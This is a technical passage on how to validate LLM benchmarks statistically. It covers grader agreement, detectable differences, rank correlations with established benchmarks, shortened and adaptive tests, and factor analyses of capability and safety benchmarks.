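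People also use "reliability" to mean agreement between graders, which is a separate matter. Raw agreement overstates how well graders agree, because two people guessing between two options would agree half the time. A simple correction is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with TASTE's labels 77% of the time, which is 0.54 after correction. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had fully scored, agreement was 83%, or 0.66 after correction.

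Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. TASTE falls below the lowest minimum, though only slightly on the better-checked pairs. TASTE does report agreement, whereas 26 of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed gave no figure corrected for chance. Caban picked those papers to illustrate various failures, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

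Disagreement over labels also limits how high a good model can score. Suppose the researcher who set a label and the one who checked it depart from the field's consensus independently and equally often. Agreement of 77% would then mean that each matches the consensus about 87% of the time. A model that always chose the consensus answer would also score about 87%, and running it more times would not change that.

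### The smallest difference a test can detect

Before building a test, its makers can calculate whether it will be large enough to detect a difference between two models. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. The smallest difference that meets this standard is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. The table assumes that both models score around 60%, and the paired column also assumes that their results on individual items have a correlation of 0.5.

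| Independent items | Detectable difference, unpaired | Detectable difference, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 20 points | 14 points |
| 300 | 11 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5,000 | 3 points | 2 points |

TASTE has enough pairs to distinguish random guessing from a model that agrees with the researchers as often as they agree with each other, but too few to distinguish most leading models from one another. For example, Fable 5 scored one point higher than Kimi K3, a difference of about one pair.

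Small tests also usually exaggerate the differences they detect. Suppose one model is truly 5 points better than another. With 92 pairs and the paired standard error assumed above, an observed gap must be at least 10 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction is at least double the true difference.

Comparisons between older and newer models need the same caution. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 51% on TASTE, and three OpenAI models released the same month each scored 48%. Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%. These results are good evidence that the newer models haven't reached the researchers' level of agreement with the labels, because a model with a true rate of 77% would almost never score as low as 51% on 92 independent pairs.

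Scores below 50% are poor evidence that newer models have become worse at judging research. A model that guesses at random would score below 50% nearly half the time, and could score as low as about 40% through ordinary bad luck. The 8-point gap between Haiku 4.5 and the OpenAI models is also well below the 14 points in the table for a paired comparison. Running later models on the benchmark can't remove the error from the original choice of pairs, because they would be tested on the same 92 pairs.

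### What the formulas leave out

All these calculations assume that the items are a fair sample of the capability. They estimate how much a score would change if someone drew more items in the same way, but they do not test whether that was a sensible way to draw them.

Jo and Wilson point out that benchmark makers don't define the population of tasks they sample from, and that they write only one wording of each question, which isn't a random draw from the natural ways of asking it. If models find that style of wording unusually easy, their scores will be too high, and adding more questions in the same style will make the scores more precise without correcting this bias.

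*SoundnessBench* (2026) shows how much the choice of prompt can change a score. The benchmark tests whether models can separate sound research proposals from unsound ones. Its original labels are proxies derived from the ICLR machine learning conference, but experts also judged a subset of the proposals. Measured against the expert judgements, LLaMA-3.3-70B identified 5.4% of the weak proposals under the standard prompt and 55.6% under a more aggressive one, while the share of strong proposals it recognised fell from 100% to 74.4%. A standard error calculated from the standard prompt alone would not account for this variation between prompts.

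Prompt wording also affects scores on TASTE. Baig and colleagues normally asked models to predict what the researchers would prefer. When they asked for the model's own preference instead, Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, above Fable 5, while Grok 4.5 fell from 58% to 50%. Some of this is probably chance, but a leaderboard based on the second prompt would have ranked a different model first.

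A score also depends on the mix of items. The two proposals answer different research questions in 74 of TASTE's pairs and the same question in the other 18. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 right, which leaves about four correct out of the 18. A guesser would do that badly less than 2% of the time, so the weakness is probably real. Baig and colleagues found that models comparing two answers to the same question gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to.

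Fable 5's overall 60% therefore depends on the ratio of 74 to 18. That ratio resulted from the filters for confident labels and clear preferences, and from the cap on repeated proposals. Nobody chose it to match the decisions a research team faces. A team that mostly compares rival answers to one question would want far more pairs of the second kind, and Fable 5's score on such a test could be well below 50%.

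## Comparing a new method with established benchmarks

The most common way to validate a new evaluation is to run the same models on it and on an established benchmark, then check how well the results agree. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call this benchmark agreement testing. Researchers cite high agreement as evidence that a new test measures the same ability as a trusted one, and low agreement as evidence that it measures something the older tests miss. They can therefore use almost any result to support the new test, so how they make the comparison matters a lot.

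### Measures of agreement

Suppose five models take both tests.

| Model | Established benchmark | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 66 |
| B | 70 | 68 |
| C | 60 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 38 |
| E | 40 | 28 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order. Five models make ten pairs, and only A and B swap places, so the agreement is 90%. Kendall's rank correlation is twice that share minus 1, or 0.8. Spearman's rank correlation depends on how far each model moves in the ranking, and here it is 0.9. The two can differ more when one model moves a long way. If the new method had put A last and left the others in order, Kendall's correlation would be 0.2 and Spearman's zero. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores, rather than the ranks, follow a straight line, and it is 0.96 for these five models.

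Prediction error is the typical gap between the new method's scores and the benchmark's. A correlation would not reveal that the new method's scores are 10 points too low on average. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can build good benchmarks, therefore reports the average error and its direction as well as ranking agreement. However, prediction error can't be calculated unless both sets of scores use the same scale, so it can't be used to compare a percentage with a time horizon in hours.

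*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses these measures in a typical way. It proposes a method for giving models Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and compares the ratings with scores on three maths competitions. The Spearman correlations were between 0.82 and 0.85. For one competition, AIME 2025, the Kendall correlation was 0.71, which means the two methods ranked about 85% of pairs of models in the same order. The 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.86, or 75% to 93% of pairs. Because all three benchmarks were maths competitions, the comparisons are closer to one check than to three independent ones.

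### How chance and the choice of models distort a correlation

With ten models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. With forty models, the interval narrows to about 0.65 to 0.89. The usual calculation converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = 0.80 and ten models, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.38. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.36 and 1.84, which convert back to correlations of 0.34 and 0.95.

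Even that is optimistic if many of the models come from the same few developers, because related models form clusters just as related questions do. Desai and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole model families to calculate their intervals.

Random error in either test pulls the correlation towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

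If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62, where 0.69 is the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Most of the shortfall from 1 is noise, but a reader might conclude that the tests measure rather different things. Dividing 0.62 by 0.69 recovers the true value, but only if the evaluator knows both reliabilities and the two tests' errors are independent. The correction also widens the confidence interval by a factor of 1/0.69, or about 1.45.

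Benchmark reports often omit reliability. In a review of medical benchmarks, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) found that only 4% reported statistics on internal consistency, a common way to estimate reliability, and 57% reported results from a single run. TASTE, the benchmark of research proposals, has a reliability between zero and about 0.4. Even at 0.4, it would correlate at only 0.63 with a perfectly reliable test of the same ability. A low correlation between TASTE and a maths exam would therefore be poor evidence that judging research and doing maths are separate skills.

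The range of ability among the models tested matters as much as the number of models. If a new method always ranked ten strong models above ten weak ones but ordered each group at random, its ranking would still have a Spearman correlation of about 0.75 with the true ranking, even though it would be useless for choosing between two of the strong models.

A good new method can correlate poorly with an established benchmark when the models compared are close in ability. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, each with random error that has a standard deviation of 5 points. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the tests will correlate at 0.90. Among leading models with a standard deviation of 3 points, they will correlate at 0.26 and rank only about 59% of pairs in the same order, assuming normal distributions. Perlitz and colleagues found that real benchmarks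 agreed less on models next to each other in the ranking than on models picked at random, and almost never agreed on the top three.

### Attempts to standardise the comparison

Perlitz and colleagues analysed more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models to see how much arbitrary choices affect the result of comparing benchmarks. The choice of reference benchmark made a large difference. AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, a set of conversations. A benchmark maker could reasonably have chosen either as the reference.

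Thresholds for "high" agreement were just as arbitrary. Some researchers use 0.7 or 0.8 for any type of correlation, although Pearson's was usually about 0.2 higher than Kendall's. Perlitz and colleagues fitted a line on which a Kendall correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.73, so the same two benchmarks would meet a threshold of 0.7 with Pearson's but not with Kendall's.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range, and a combined reference built from every suitable benchmark. They also recommend reporting agreement separately for small groups of neighbouring models. Instead of setting a fixed threshold, they compare the new benchmark's agreement with the reference to that of existing benchmarks, and accept the new one unless it falls more than one standard deviation below their average. Combining references, choosing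 models better and replacing the fixed threshold reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

That makes agreement tests more repeatable, but it doesn't make the reference valid. If agreement scores followed a normal distribution, about 84% of benchmarks would pass automatically. A new test that avoided a fault shared by all the older ones might fail. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, a later version of the work, still defines validation as agreement with established benchmarks.

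*The Measure of All Measures* rates benchmarks on how difficult they are, how cleanly they separate models and how varied their content is. A benchmark can score well on all three without agreeing with an older test, but high scores don't show what it measures, since a hard and varied set of trick questions could also earn them.

### What a low correlation can mean

A low correlation with established benchmarks may mean that the new method is poor, that it measures something the benchmarks miss, or that the two define the same concept differently. The correlation alone is not enough to determine which of these is true.

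When a new method correlates weakly with an established benchmark, noise is the easiest cause to check. Suppose the correlation is 0.35. If both tests have a reliability of 0.9, correcting for noise raises it only to 0.39, and the difference between the tests needs another explanation. If the new method's reliability is 0.3 and the benchmark's is still 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.67, and it makes sense to add items to the new method before arguing about what it measures.

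When noise doesn't explain why two benchmarks give different results, evaluators have to examine the tasks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) examined tests of whether training techniques stop image classifiers from relying on misleading clues, such as the water behind a water bird. Techniques that did well on one of these tests, Waterbirds, tended to do badly on another, NICO++. Saturation didn't cause this, since average scores were 78.4 and 37.8, with a similar spread on both. The paper sets out conditions that a valid test of this kind should meet and checks each benchmark against them. That seems better than averaging the two, because an average of a valid test and an invalid one is hard to interpret.

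*BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool that finds the benchmark items relevant to a user's stated purpose, so the user can see whether conflicting rankings come from different grading criteria, wording or scope. A hospital might discover that one test of "medical summarising" rewards short answers and another rewards complete ones. Both tests could be sound, so the hospital would need to decide which kind of answer it wants.

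### Shortened tests

Agreement is easier to test when the new method is a shortened version of an old benchmark, because the target is clearly the score on the full test. Benchmarks are shortened to save computing time. One run of a large model on HELM, a collection of many benchmarks, took 4,200 hours of GPU time, according to *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025).

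The usual procedure is:

1. Collect item-by-item results from earlier models on the full benchmark.
2. Group the items that tend to be right or wrong for the same models, and keep one item from each group.
3. Run the new model on those items only.
4. Use the earlier models' results to estimate its full score.

*Anchor Points* (2023) was an early example of estimating a model's benchmark score from one representative item in each group of items. If three groups contained 500, 300 and 200 items, and a new model got only the representatives of the first two right, a simple estimate weighted by group size would be 80%. In practice, the groups are smaller and more numerous.

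tinyBenchmarks, from 2024, used about 100 items per benchmark and added item response theory. The version that many later methods use gives each model an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones:

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The values of a and b come from earlier models' results, and θ is then calculated from the new model's answers. metabench came next and selected the most informative items, about 143 per benchmark in later comparisons.

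Adaptive testing chooses different items for each model. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative item left. The information an item provides about ability is a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the chance of a correct answer, so it is greatest when p is one half. An item with a = 1.5 provides information of 0.56 if its difficulty matches the model's ability, but only 0.02 if its difficulty is three units below that ability.

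In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) calibrated such a test on 102 models and tried it on six others during their training. The adaptive test mainly improved precision. When both tests used 100 items, its scores varied less between stages of training than those of tinyBenchmarks (6.1 against 30.5 on the paper's measure). To check validity, they used scores on one benchmark to predict models' ranks on another benchmark of the same ability. The predictions were off by an average of 8.7 places, against 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks. With 143 items, the average error was 8.6 places against 8.7 for metabench, which is hardly an improvement.

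*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calibrated its items on more than 3,000 models. Test length varies because testing stops once the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen limit. That standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 20 well-matched items with 0.56 units of information each would bring it to about 0.3. An evaluator can then estimate every model's ability with the same precision, provided the calibration still holds.

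### When the new model is better than the old ones

The calibration comes from earlier models, but evaluators most want to test newer and stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. In one set of trials, they randomly chose which models supplied the calibration results and which had their scores predicted. In the other, the weakest half supplied the results and the methods predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points with 50 items.

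| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Average of random items with a correction for their difficulty | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar models, careful selection of items mattered little. A regression trained to predict full scores from results on random items did better than tinyBenchmarks. With stronger models, the regression's error more than quadrupled, while tinyBenchmarks only lost its advantage over a plain average. Increasing the number of items from 50 to 200 reduced the regression's error only to 11.1 points, but cut the plain average's error to 2.0. The regression's error was systematic because the relationship it had learned no longer held.

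The corrected average is more robust. Suppose a model gets 60% on 50 items from a 1,000-item benchmark. A regression uses the earlier models' results to predict the new model's score on each item, and the predictions average 58% on the 50 items and 55% on the rest. The sample was apparently about 3 points too easy, so the estimate drops to about 57%. If the predictions are bad, the error affects both averages and tends to cancel. This method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were stronger, though only by 12.6% on average.

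Zhang and colleagues also write that a plain random sample of twice the size beats every other method, even for similar models, but their averages don't quite support this. One hundred random items gave an average error of 3.3 points, whereas the regression had an average error of 2.9 points with 50 items.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that random sampling is hard to beat. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that very short tests could correlate well with the full benchmark and still fail to separate similar models. Ten well-chosen items were enough for a rough impression, but once a test had enough items to separate similar models, random selection did about as well as other selection methods.

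Agent tests have fewer tasks and fewer earlier results to learn from. *cua-speedrun* (2026) used results from nine models to shorten OSWorld, which tests the use of a computer's graphical interface. With 32 tasks, a selection method inspired by item response theory had an average error of 8.1 points, compared with 5.9 for random selection. Selecting tasks at random within each difficulty level reduced the error to 5.1, and the best method reached 4.4. Nine models are probably too few to estimate the properties of individual tasks well.

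Several newer methods try to limit dependence on earlier models. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) first runs a common set of items, then uses the answers to find the most similar earlier models and choose further items accordingly. *ProEval* (2026) was more accurate than random sampling with only 1% of each benchmark's items. In a harder setting that required it to transfer what it had learned, it was less accurate than random sampling on three of nine datasets. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) improves on random sampling without needing a large archive of old results.

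Some methods estimate a model's benchmark scores without running the benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts models' scores on 133 benchmarks from their scores on others, and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) covers cases where few models have been tested on the same items. This may save a developer money, but the predicted scores are unsuitable for validating a new method because they agree with the other benchmarks by construction. A model with an unusual new ability would look ordinary until someone ran the real test.

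### Hardt's case for rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that the ranking of models is the result that benchmarks can reliably provide. In image recognition, rankings mostly stayed the same across datasets even though scores changed. The ranking on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely matched the ranking on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset meant to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

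Hardt concedes that language models have weakened this case. Developers train them on different collections of web text, so one model's training data may contain far more material resembling the test than another's. In tests that combine many tasks, adding a weak model can also change the ranking of the top models.

In the combined reference that Perlitz and colleagues recommend, adding a model can change how two others rank, because each model's score is the average share of rivals it beats. For example, if A beats B on one test and B beats A on another, they tie. If a third model, C, then finishes between them on the first test and last on the second, A beats 75% of its rivals on average and B only 50%, even though A and B perform the same as before.

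*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes correcting for unequal preparation by giving every model the same training on material from the benchmark before testing it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average Kendall correlation between benchmarks was 0.52 without the extra training, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With the training, the correlation rose to 0.76, or 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The correlation between the two maths tests rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in how models were prepared, so a low correlation doesn't always mean that the tests measure different abilities.

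The wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), helps to explain why agreement was so high after training. It can't explain the improvement, since the same models were tested before and after training. Rankings of leading models, however, might agree much less. The procedure also requires at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark and permission to train each model, which rules out many agent tests and closed models. It ranks models by what they could do after training, whereas a buyer may want to know what they can do now.

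In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo accepts much of Hardt's evidence but thinks it justifies only some uses. When researchers made a fresh test set for ImageNet, scores fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of models barely changed. Koyejo takes this as proof that rankings can survive a change of test, but not that they generally do. Training aimed at the test can reorder models, and so can saturation. On MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports scores of about 99.87%, which leaves very little room to rank models.

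Koyejo's other objection is that a ranking is not enough for everyone who uses the score. A developer choosing between two training recipes can work with a ranking, and a mistake usually wastes only time. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe to release needs an absolute measure, because the best of five models may still be dangerous. Hardt doesn't claim that benchmarks provide this, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises Hardt's view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

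Agreement with established benchmarks can support a new method that only ranks models, at least over the range of models compared. A time horizon also makes a claim about level, such as that a model succeeds on half of all four-hour tasks. Rank correlation with established benchmarks can't test that claim, because the correlation would be the same if every time horizon were twice as long as it should be.

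## Testing what benchmarks measure from the pattern of scores

When two tests disagree, their correlation can't show which one is flawed. Scores from many models on many tests give an evaluator more evidence. Suppose developers have labeled two tests as reasoning tests and two as bias tests. The table shows the rank correlations one might see if all four labels are correct, and those one might see if Bias A actually measures reasoning.

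| Tests compared | All names right | Bias A really measures reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning A with Reasoning B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bias A with Bias B | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Bias A with the reasoning tests | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bias B with the reasoning tests | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The 0.2 correlation between the bias tests doesn't by itself show which one is misnamed, but the 0.7 in the next row suggests it is Bias A.

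Campbell and Fiske set out this approach in 1959 for studies that measure every concept by every method. AI benchmarks don't form such a set, because different teams wrote them in whatever format suited each one. The analyst therefore has to sort them by concept and method first.

### How Desai and colleagues built their table

Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models; 17 of the benchmarks tested capability and 39 tested safety. The models came from 31 families, and those with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. If a benchmark had more than 1,000 items, the team sampled 1,000.

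They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each benchmark's makers said it measured. The capability groups were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The safety groups were refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal (turning down harmless ones), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. These groups are broad. For example, "reasoning" covers school maths, law-school logic puzzles and matching records in a database.

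The main analysis left out eight benchmarks, four of which were saturated. On the other four, three models ranked differently than in HELM's published results, mainly because the scoring program couldn't match the form of their answers. In one of these, bAbI, the prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed two, such as "west north" for a route from the office to the garden. On those 52 items, 47 of the models scored zero.

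For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues averaged the rank correlations between benchmarks in the same group and between benchmarks in different groups. They also looked at individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. For each pair of these benchmarks, they fitted a simpler version of the item response model used for shortened tests, one in which items differ in difficulty but not in discrimination.

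They fitted it once with a single ability per AI model for both benchmarks, and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. Each time they used 80% of the answers for fitting and predicted the other 20%.

They graded the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If using separate abilities raises the AUC noticeably, the two benchmarks seem to depend on different things; otherwise, one ability is enough to describe both.

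### Reasoning, knowledge and refusal

Capability tests correlated as strongly with tests of other capabilities as with tests of the same one. The two average correlations were equal to two decimal places when summarisation, which was distinct from the other capabilities, was left out. Predictions of individual answers gave a similar result.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
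|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| One reasoning test and one knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 0.010 |
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Separating a reasoning test from a knowledge test improved the predictions less than separating two reasoning tests did. When a developer reports separate scores for reasoning and knowledge, the two scores may therefore measure much the same thing.

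The test conditions may have made the two kinds of benchmark more alike. On most multiple-choice tests, the models had to reply with only a letter, and Desai and colleagues initially limited replies to five tokens (fragments of words). Many models therefore couldn't write out their reasoning before answering, which could make a reasoning test more like a test of recall.

The average correlation between safety tests with the same label was 0.29 lower than between capability tests with the same label, and many correlations among refusal, safety detection and bias tests were near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the tests are badly built, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate.

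Refusal and over-refusal were easy to distinguish. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so good scores on one test went with bad scores on the other (rank correlation −0.42). But the 0.062 in the table exaggerates how separate they are, because a statistical model with one shared ability can't represent a trait, such as caution, that helps on one test and hurts on the other. It therefore predicts badly even if caution explains both results.

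Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, in absolute value, with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts. The average gap was only 0.04, but some individual benchmarks gave a much clearer result.

### Two bias tests that may measure something else

For a benchmark under suspicion, Desai and colleagues calculated a relabelling statistic:

average correlation with tests of the suspected concept − average correlation with tests of the stated concept

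They ignored the sign of each correlation. In the imaginary example above, Bias A would score 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. When reasoning was the suspected concept, the score for the share of BBQ questions answered correctly was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ also has a bias score, which measures the direction of the mistakes, but developers more often report the share of correct answers.

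DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, had a statistic of 0.14 in favour of knowledge. It asks models to predict whether people with various characteristics earn more than $50,000 a year, and it lowers a model's score if the predictions differ by race or gender. A model that knows more about real inequality may produce larger differences and get a worse score. As a check, the team applied the same procedure to OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Its statistics were between −0.62 and −0.52 for every capability they tried, so the procedure doesn't relabel every benchmark as a test of some capability.

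It was easy for BBQ to lose its label as a bias test, because bias tests correlate so poorly with each other. Almost any test related to capability would correlate better with the reasoning tests, which correlate strongly with each other. But a separate analysis of BBQ's individual questions on a different set of models, described below, also linked them with reasoning.

### Format or concept?

Two tests may agree because they work the same way. Desai and colleagues compared correlations between different bias tests covering the same group of people, such as the gender questions in BBQ and DecodingTrust, with correlations between versions of one test, such as BBQ's gender and race questions. The correlation between versions of one test was higher by 0.72 on average. Comparing a new measure of gender bias with a race version in the same format would therefore do very little to validate it.

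The team also used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. With three formats (multiple choice, exact match and grading by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. With only two (grading by a language model and everything else), the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to about zero for concept.

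This second analysis is less convincing than it looks, because the regression could hardly separate the effect of grading by a language model from the effect of testing refusal. The analysis covered tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Only refusal tests were graded by a language model, and all of them were except a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench. That version did behave more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, which is better evidence for an effect of format, but it is only one benchmark.

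Most of the results don't seem to depend on old models or on one grader. Desai and colleagues split the models by release date at October 2024, and eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The ninth, the OR-Bench check, pointed the same way, but there were too few models to be sure. All nine held when a different model regraded four of the benchmarks.

They acknowledge that benchmark makers' vague definitions limit what they can conclude. Their item response model also assumes that each benchmark measures one quality, but some sound measures combine several. For example, the Apgar score for newborn babies adds up five signs of health that need not rise and fall together. The data exclude agent tests and any other task with more than one turn.

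The main limitation of the result for reasoning and knowledge is that the analysis doesn't account for general ability. A model with 685 billion parameters will usually beat one with 0.5 billion at everything, so even tests of quite different skills will rank the two in the same order.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis is the standard way to separate a general influence from more specific ones. It explains the correlations among many tests by a few latent factors, which are not observed but inferred from the scores. In the simplest version, each test score is one common factor multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a part unique to that test, which includes chance error. With standardised scores, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

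Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor. The correlations between them should be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If the last two tests correlate at 0.75 instead of 0.56, they share something the general factor doesn't account for, and the analyst might add a second factor. The analyst then has to name each factor by deciding what the tests with high loadings on it have in common.

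Two unrelated skills can also produce a common factor if the same cause improves both. Suppose a chemistry test and a poetry test each correlate at 0.7 with model size. If they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If their observed correlation is 0.65, removing the effect of size leaves a correlation of (0.65 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.31.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that earlier factor analyses of AI models did not allow for model size, so the main "capability" they found is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Psychologists designed factor analysis for people, who have no equivalent of scaling laws, the regular improvements that come from making a language model larger and training it on more data.

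Computer scientists have tended to make the opposite mistake. They predict performance from model size or from summaries of benchmark scores, but treat the scores as free of measurement error. Their summaries therefore reflect the quirks of particular benchmarks and predict scores on new benchmarks less well.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines factor analysis with the scaling-law approach. It assumes that an AI model's size influences its capabilities, and that those capabilities determine its scores, with some error. This seems better than subtracting the effect of size from the scores and analysing what is left, because a larger model may really be more capable, and the subtraction would remove that difference. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the structured model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and it removed the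 dominant factor that had tracked size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach.

### Release date and economic benchmarks

Leading developers mostly keep the size of their models secret, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which represent paid work or tasks with tools, measure something that academic tests miss. Zhu took scores on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard on July 6, 2026. Four were economic: GDPval (which compares the quality of professional work), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (which sets command-line tasks), and two tests of agents from the τ-Bench family. The leaderboard lists some models several times at different reasoning settings. The main results use only the 96 entries that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

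In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share (common variance). Release date explained about half of the variation in this factor (R² = 0.505). When a buyer compares models released a year apart, part of the difference in scores therefore reflects their release dates. Comparing models released within a few months of each other avoids much of this effect.

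Zhu repeated the analysis after removing the straight-line trend with release date from every benchmark. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop Zhu had set in advance as the threshold. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so its size is very uncertain. With one entry per base model, the drop was 24.1 points. The adjustment also removes some real progress, since newer models are better trained.

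Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors the data supported. This method keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed, both before and after the adjustment for date. By the rule set in advance, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

When Zhu kept three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. However, "economic" may be the wrong name for what these tests share, because other tests also loaded heavily on this factor. A test of broad knowledge had a loading of 0.69, higher than two of the four economic benchmarks, and a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, had a loading of 0.82.

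The predictive test gave a different result. Zhu hid each of four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, using either their average or three factors calculated from them. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. For one of the four benchmarks, τ²-Bench, the interval included zero.

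The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, and the average gain across all eight was slightly larger, at 0.048. So the 12 benchmarks contain some information that a single average loses, but this is not evidence that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Testing that would require hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, which Zhu did not do.

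### Why the structural and predictive tests disagree

Zhu's predictive test supports adding factors if they reduce the error consistently, even by a small amount, whereas parallel analysis supports a second factor only if it is large compared with those in random data.

That requirement is hard to meet when the first factor is so dominant. Parallel analysis measures the size of each factor by its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues of 12 standardised benchmarks always add up to 12. Before the adjustment for date, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other 11 combined. The second eigenvalue was 0.91 and needed to exceed 1.57, which is nearly two-thirds of that 2.47.

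Zhu attributes the failure to find a second factor partly to the small number of models. More models would lower the threshold, but in random data the second eigenvalue can't average less than about 1, however large the sample, so an observed value of 0.91 would still fall below it. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks measure only one thing. Other studies that Zhu cites found three factors among 27 tasks and eight among 44 benchmarks, and the number depended partly on the rule for keeping factors.

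The predictive result has a weakness too. Zhu got it with ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs while keeping the weights small, and with a similar linear method, but methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result. Using three factors instead of the average raised the mean squared error by 0.23 for a random forest and by 0.18 for gradient boosting.

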